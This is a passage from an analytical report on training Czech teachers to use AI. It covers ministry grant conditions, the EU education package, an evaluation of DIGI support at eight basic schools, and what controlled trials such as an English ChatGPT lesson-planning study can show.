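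In its July 2026 slides for applicants, MŠMT requires each participating school to involve a member of its leadership and at least half of its teaching staff. Each of these teachers must complete 16 lessons of joint training and 10 of individual training, each lasting 45 minutes. That is 19.5 hours on AI, at least twice what the average DIGI participant spent on all digital topics. Part of the joint training must come at the start of the project and the rest later, so teachers can try things in between and come back with questions.

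Every participating school must also adopt internal rules for using AI safely. This addresses a weakness the survey found, that most schools had trained their teachers without adopting school-wide rules. Each project needs a security expert and must choose at least one activity from a list that includes lesson preparation, tracking pupils' progress, school management and an "AI ambassador" who helps colleagues with both the technology and the teaching.

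These conditions mean that the grants will reach few schools. The budget would cover 20 projects of the largest size or 150 of the smallest. With five schools in each, the grants would reach between 100 and 750 schools, some of them probably kindergartens, and spending per school would be between 400,000 and 3 million crowns. DIGI cost about 79,000 crowns for each school that used it, including guides and computer consultants. Projects may include more than five schools, which would spread the money over more schools.

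Applicants must also have done some work on AI in education in 2025. This should keep out companies that have only just taken up the subject, but it favours organisations already active in it. A small school that has never done anything with AI can join only if an experienced applicant invites it. The schools that most need help may therefore be the least likely to get it, unless applicants seek them out.

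Applications close at the end of December, so most projects will probably not start before 2027, about a year after AIDIG ended. In the meantime, schools can pay for courses from their own budgets, which most leaders in the survey were willing to do. The ministry does not require projects to keep anything going after they finish (the last must end by August 2029), because AI tools become outdated so quickly. That is reasonable for software but less so for mentoring or an AI ambassador, which teachers will still need when the tools change.

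### The European Commission's package

On 5 November 2026 the European Commission presented an education package that covers AI among other subjects. The Commission plans to pilot an AI Literacy Certificate from the school year 2027/28, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). Novinky.cz's *Umělá inteligence mění školy. Brusel chce připravit žáky i učitele* (2026) reports that the certificate is meant for 15-year-olds. In the Czech Republic it would therefore apply to pupils at the end of basic school or the start of secondary school.

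A certificate for pupils could change what schools need from teacher training, because teachers would have to explain how AI works and when to doubt it, as well as use it to prepare worksheets. This would be a bigger change for basic schools, where only 43% of teachers let pupils use AI in lessons at least sometimes.

The package includes an EU Teachers Agenda, which calls for better initial education and continuing training and stresses that teachers should have a say in how schools use AI. From 2027, Teacher Academies are to support school leaders and new teachers. The focus on new teachers makes sense, because they were the least satisfied in the NPI's survey with their opportunities to learn about digital trends.

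The EU's Teachers Agenda would not oblige the Czech government to train anyone. It is a proposed Council recommendation, which needs the member states' approval and is non-binding, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026) explains. Dedicated support for schools from Erasmus+, the EU's education programme, is due to start in 2027, so the ministry's grants matter more for Czech schools that want AI training now.

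The package could also complicate the NPI's advice on licences, which recommends AI tools within the systems of two American companies. *Commission launches Call for Evidence on new Education Package* (European Commission, 2026), which invited comments in July, includes digital sovereignty among the aims for digital education. Schools already use the two companies' systems, and moving teachers to others would take time and money, so the advice is sensible for now. But if schools change supplier, training in general habits, such as checking answers and leaving out names, will remain more useful than a course on one company's assistant.

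### Eight basic schools

The NPI's evaluation of DIGI at eight basic schools is the most detailed account of how Czech schools use digital training. Between late May and early July 2025, NPI researchers held 18 interviews with 27 people, including heads or their deputies, informatics teachers and teachers of other subjects. The researchers asked about the previous five years, so the interviews cover the pandemic and the curriculum revision as well as AI.

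The NPI chose the eight schools from basic schools that had used DIGI's support. It took only basic schools because these had already had to introduce the revised curriculum. It preferred schools that had rated their own digital situation as good in the 2024 survey, and it looked for schools that had used different amounts of DIGI's support. It gave up on covering different regions because it needed people willing to talk, and three of the eight schools are in the Moravian-Silesian Region.

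| School | Pupils it can take | Hours of DIGI support | People who took part | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 330 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 540 | 63 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 950 | 129 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 720 | 524 | 48 | 11 |
| 7 | 60 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 80 | 14 | 1 | 14 |

School 6 used almost two thirds of all the hours. Six of the eight schools used less than the national average of 76 hours, and five of them had no more than three participants. The courses that schools chose most often covered the revised curriculum, data, algorithms and programming, and none of these courses was about AI.

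The eight schools had changed a great deal in five years. Teachers used online platforms daily, informatics lessons included robotics and programming, and every school had a 3D printer. But interviewees mostly credited the pandemic, which forced everyone to teach online, and the money for equipment. They gave training less credit than either, and some said it came too late for schools that switched to the new curriculum in 2021.

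School 1 is the clearest example of AI training. Its teachers usually chose their own courses, and the only digital training that a larger part of the staff attended was on generative AI. It gave them a basic idea of what the tools could do and helped them get over their initial shyness. Only two people from the school had used DIGI's support, so the AI training must have come from somewhere else. A leader there could truthfully have reported AI training in the survey, but making teachers less afraid of chatbots, though useful, is still some way from changing their lessons.

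Teachers' comments on digital training in general help explain why only some of it reaches the classroom. They valued tips they could use the next day, a chance to try a tool without pupils watching, and materials they could return to later. They disliked general theory, lecturers who had not taught for years, and demonstrations of paid tools their school could not afford. When the researchers asked what was missing, their answers included AI training, especially on Copilot, the Microsoft assistant that some of them already had in Teams.

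Teachers often did not pass on what they had learned, even from good training. Most of the schools had both enthusiasts and more conservative teachers, and the enthusiasts took the courses. Some were too shy to present what they had learned to the whole staff. Small schools with mixed-age classes shared more because their few teachers already talk to each other. Time was another problem, since someone has to cover lessons for a teacher who is away on a course. One ICT coordinator preferred to study in her free time so that nobody had to cover hers.

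These findings support the ministry's decision to require half of a school's staff to take part in its new projects. If two people out of 30 attend a course and do not pass on what they learned, the school can report that it has trained teachers, but most lessons stay the same. Even half may not be enough, because reluctant teachers can still opt out.

Eight schools can show how training succeeds or fails in particular places but not how common either outcome is, and NPI ČR warns against generalising from them. It is also impossible to tell whether DIGI helped, because all eight schools had used its support and were doing fairly well. The survey had no schools without support, or where support had failed, to compare them with. School 2 was among the best equipped of the eight and relied mainly on its own resources and partner schools. It had used only ten hours of DIGI support, which suggests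 that a school can do well with very little. The interviewers worked for the institute that had provided the training, so some people may have been more polite about it.

### What inspectors could see

Observing lessons would be a good way to check what teachers report. The NPI cites the Czech School Inspectorate's work on digital skills, but both publications, a report on pupils' digital competence and the Czech results of ICILS 2023 (an international study of computer literacy), came out in 2024. They are therefore too old to confirm or refute the NPI's finding that 44% of teachers used AI in lessons at least once a month in 2025.

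Any future inspection figure will probably be much lower than 44%, even if teachers answered honestly. Suppose every teacher gives 80 lessons a month and the 44% each use AI in one of them. An inspector visiting lessons at random would see AI in about one lesson in 180, or about one in 45 if those teachers used it once a week. To compare the two kinds of figure fairly, inspectors would also have to ask the teachers they visit how often they use AI.

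### Controlled trials

To find out whether training changes teaching, researchers need to compare trained teachers with similar teachers who have not had it yet. A survey can't do this, because teachers who like AI are more likely both to take a course and to use AI afterwards.

The best-known trial in this area, which the Education Endowment Foundation funded in England in 2024, tested ChatGPT for lesson planning with 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools. One group used ChatGPT with a written guide, and the other planned without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 31% less time planning for pupils aged 11 to 13, a difference of about 25 minutes a week. A panel that compared samples of the materials found no noticeable difference in quality. The trial did not measure pupils' results.

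This is good evidence that teachers can save time with a chatbot, but it shows little about the effect of training. One group had both the chatbot and the guide and the other had neither, so the guide may have produced much of the saving or none of it. To test the guide alone, both groups would need the chatbot. Such a test would also be more useful to Czech schools now, since more than four fifths of teachers in the NPI's survey already used AI. Chatbots have also improved greatly since 2024, which could make a guide less necessary or give it more to cover.

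If the ministry's 19.5 hours of training saved a Czech teacher 25 minutes a week, the saving found in the English trial, the teacher would need about 47 weeks of teaching to recover the time spent on it, which is more than a school year. Teachers who already plan with AI would probably save less. The main justification for such long training therefore has to be better lessons, safer use of data and fairer grading, which the English trial either did not measure or did not find to improve.

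The European project AI4T developed, tested and evaluated an online AI course for teachers in France, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Slovenia. Its 17 partners included ministries, universities and training providers. Czech teachers did not take part, but the project lets others translate and adapt the materials, so a Czech provider could use them.

The ministry's new grants could supply the missing Czech evidence at little extra cost. Projects must keep records of training, describe their schools' rules, submit at least one piece of work for each teacher who completes the training, and fill in a final questionnaire. This will show that the training took place, but not whether lessons would have changed without it. Because projects can last up to three years, applicants could randomly assign schools to start in the first or second year, and compare the two groups before the second one begins.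 A project with only five schools would be too small for this, but 20 projects using the same measures would include at least 100 schools, compared with 68 in the English trial.
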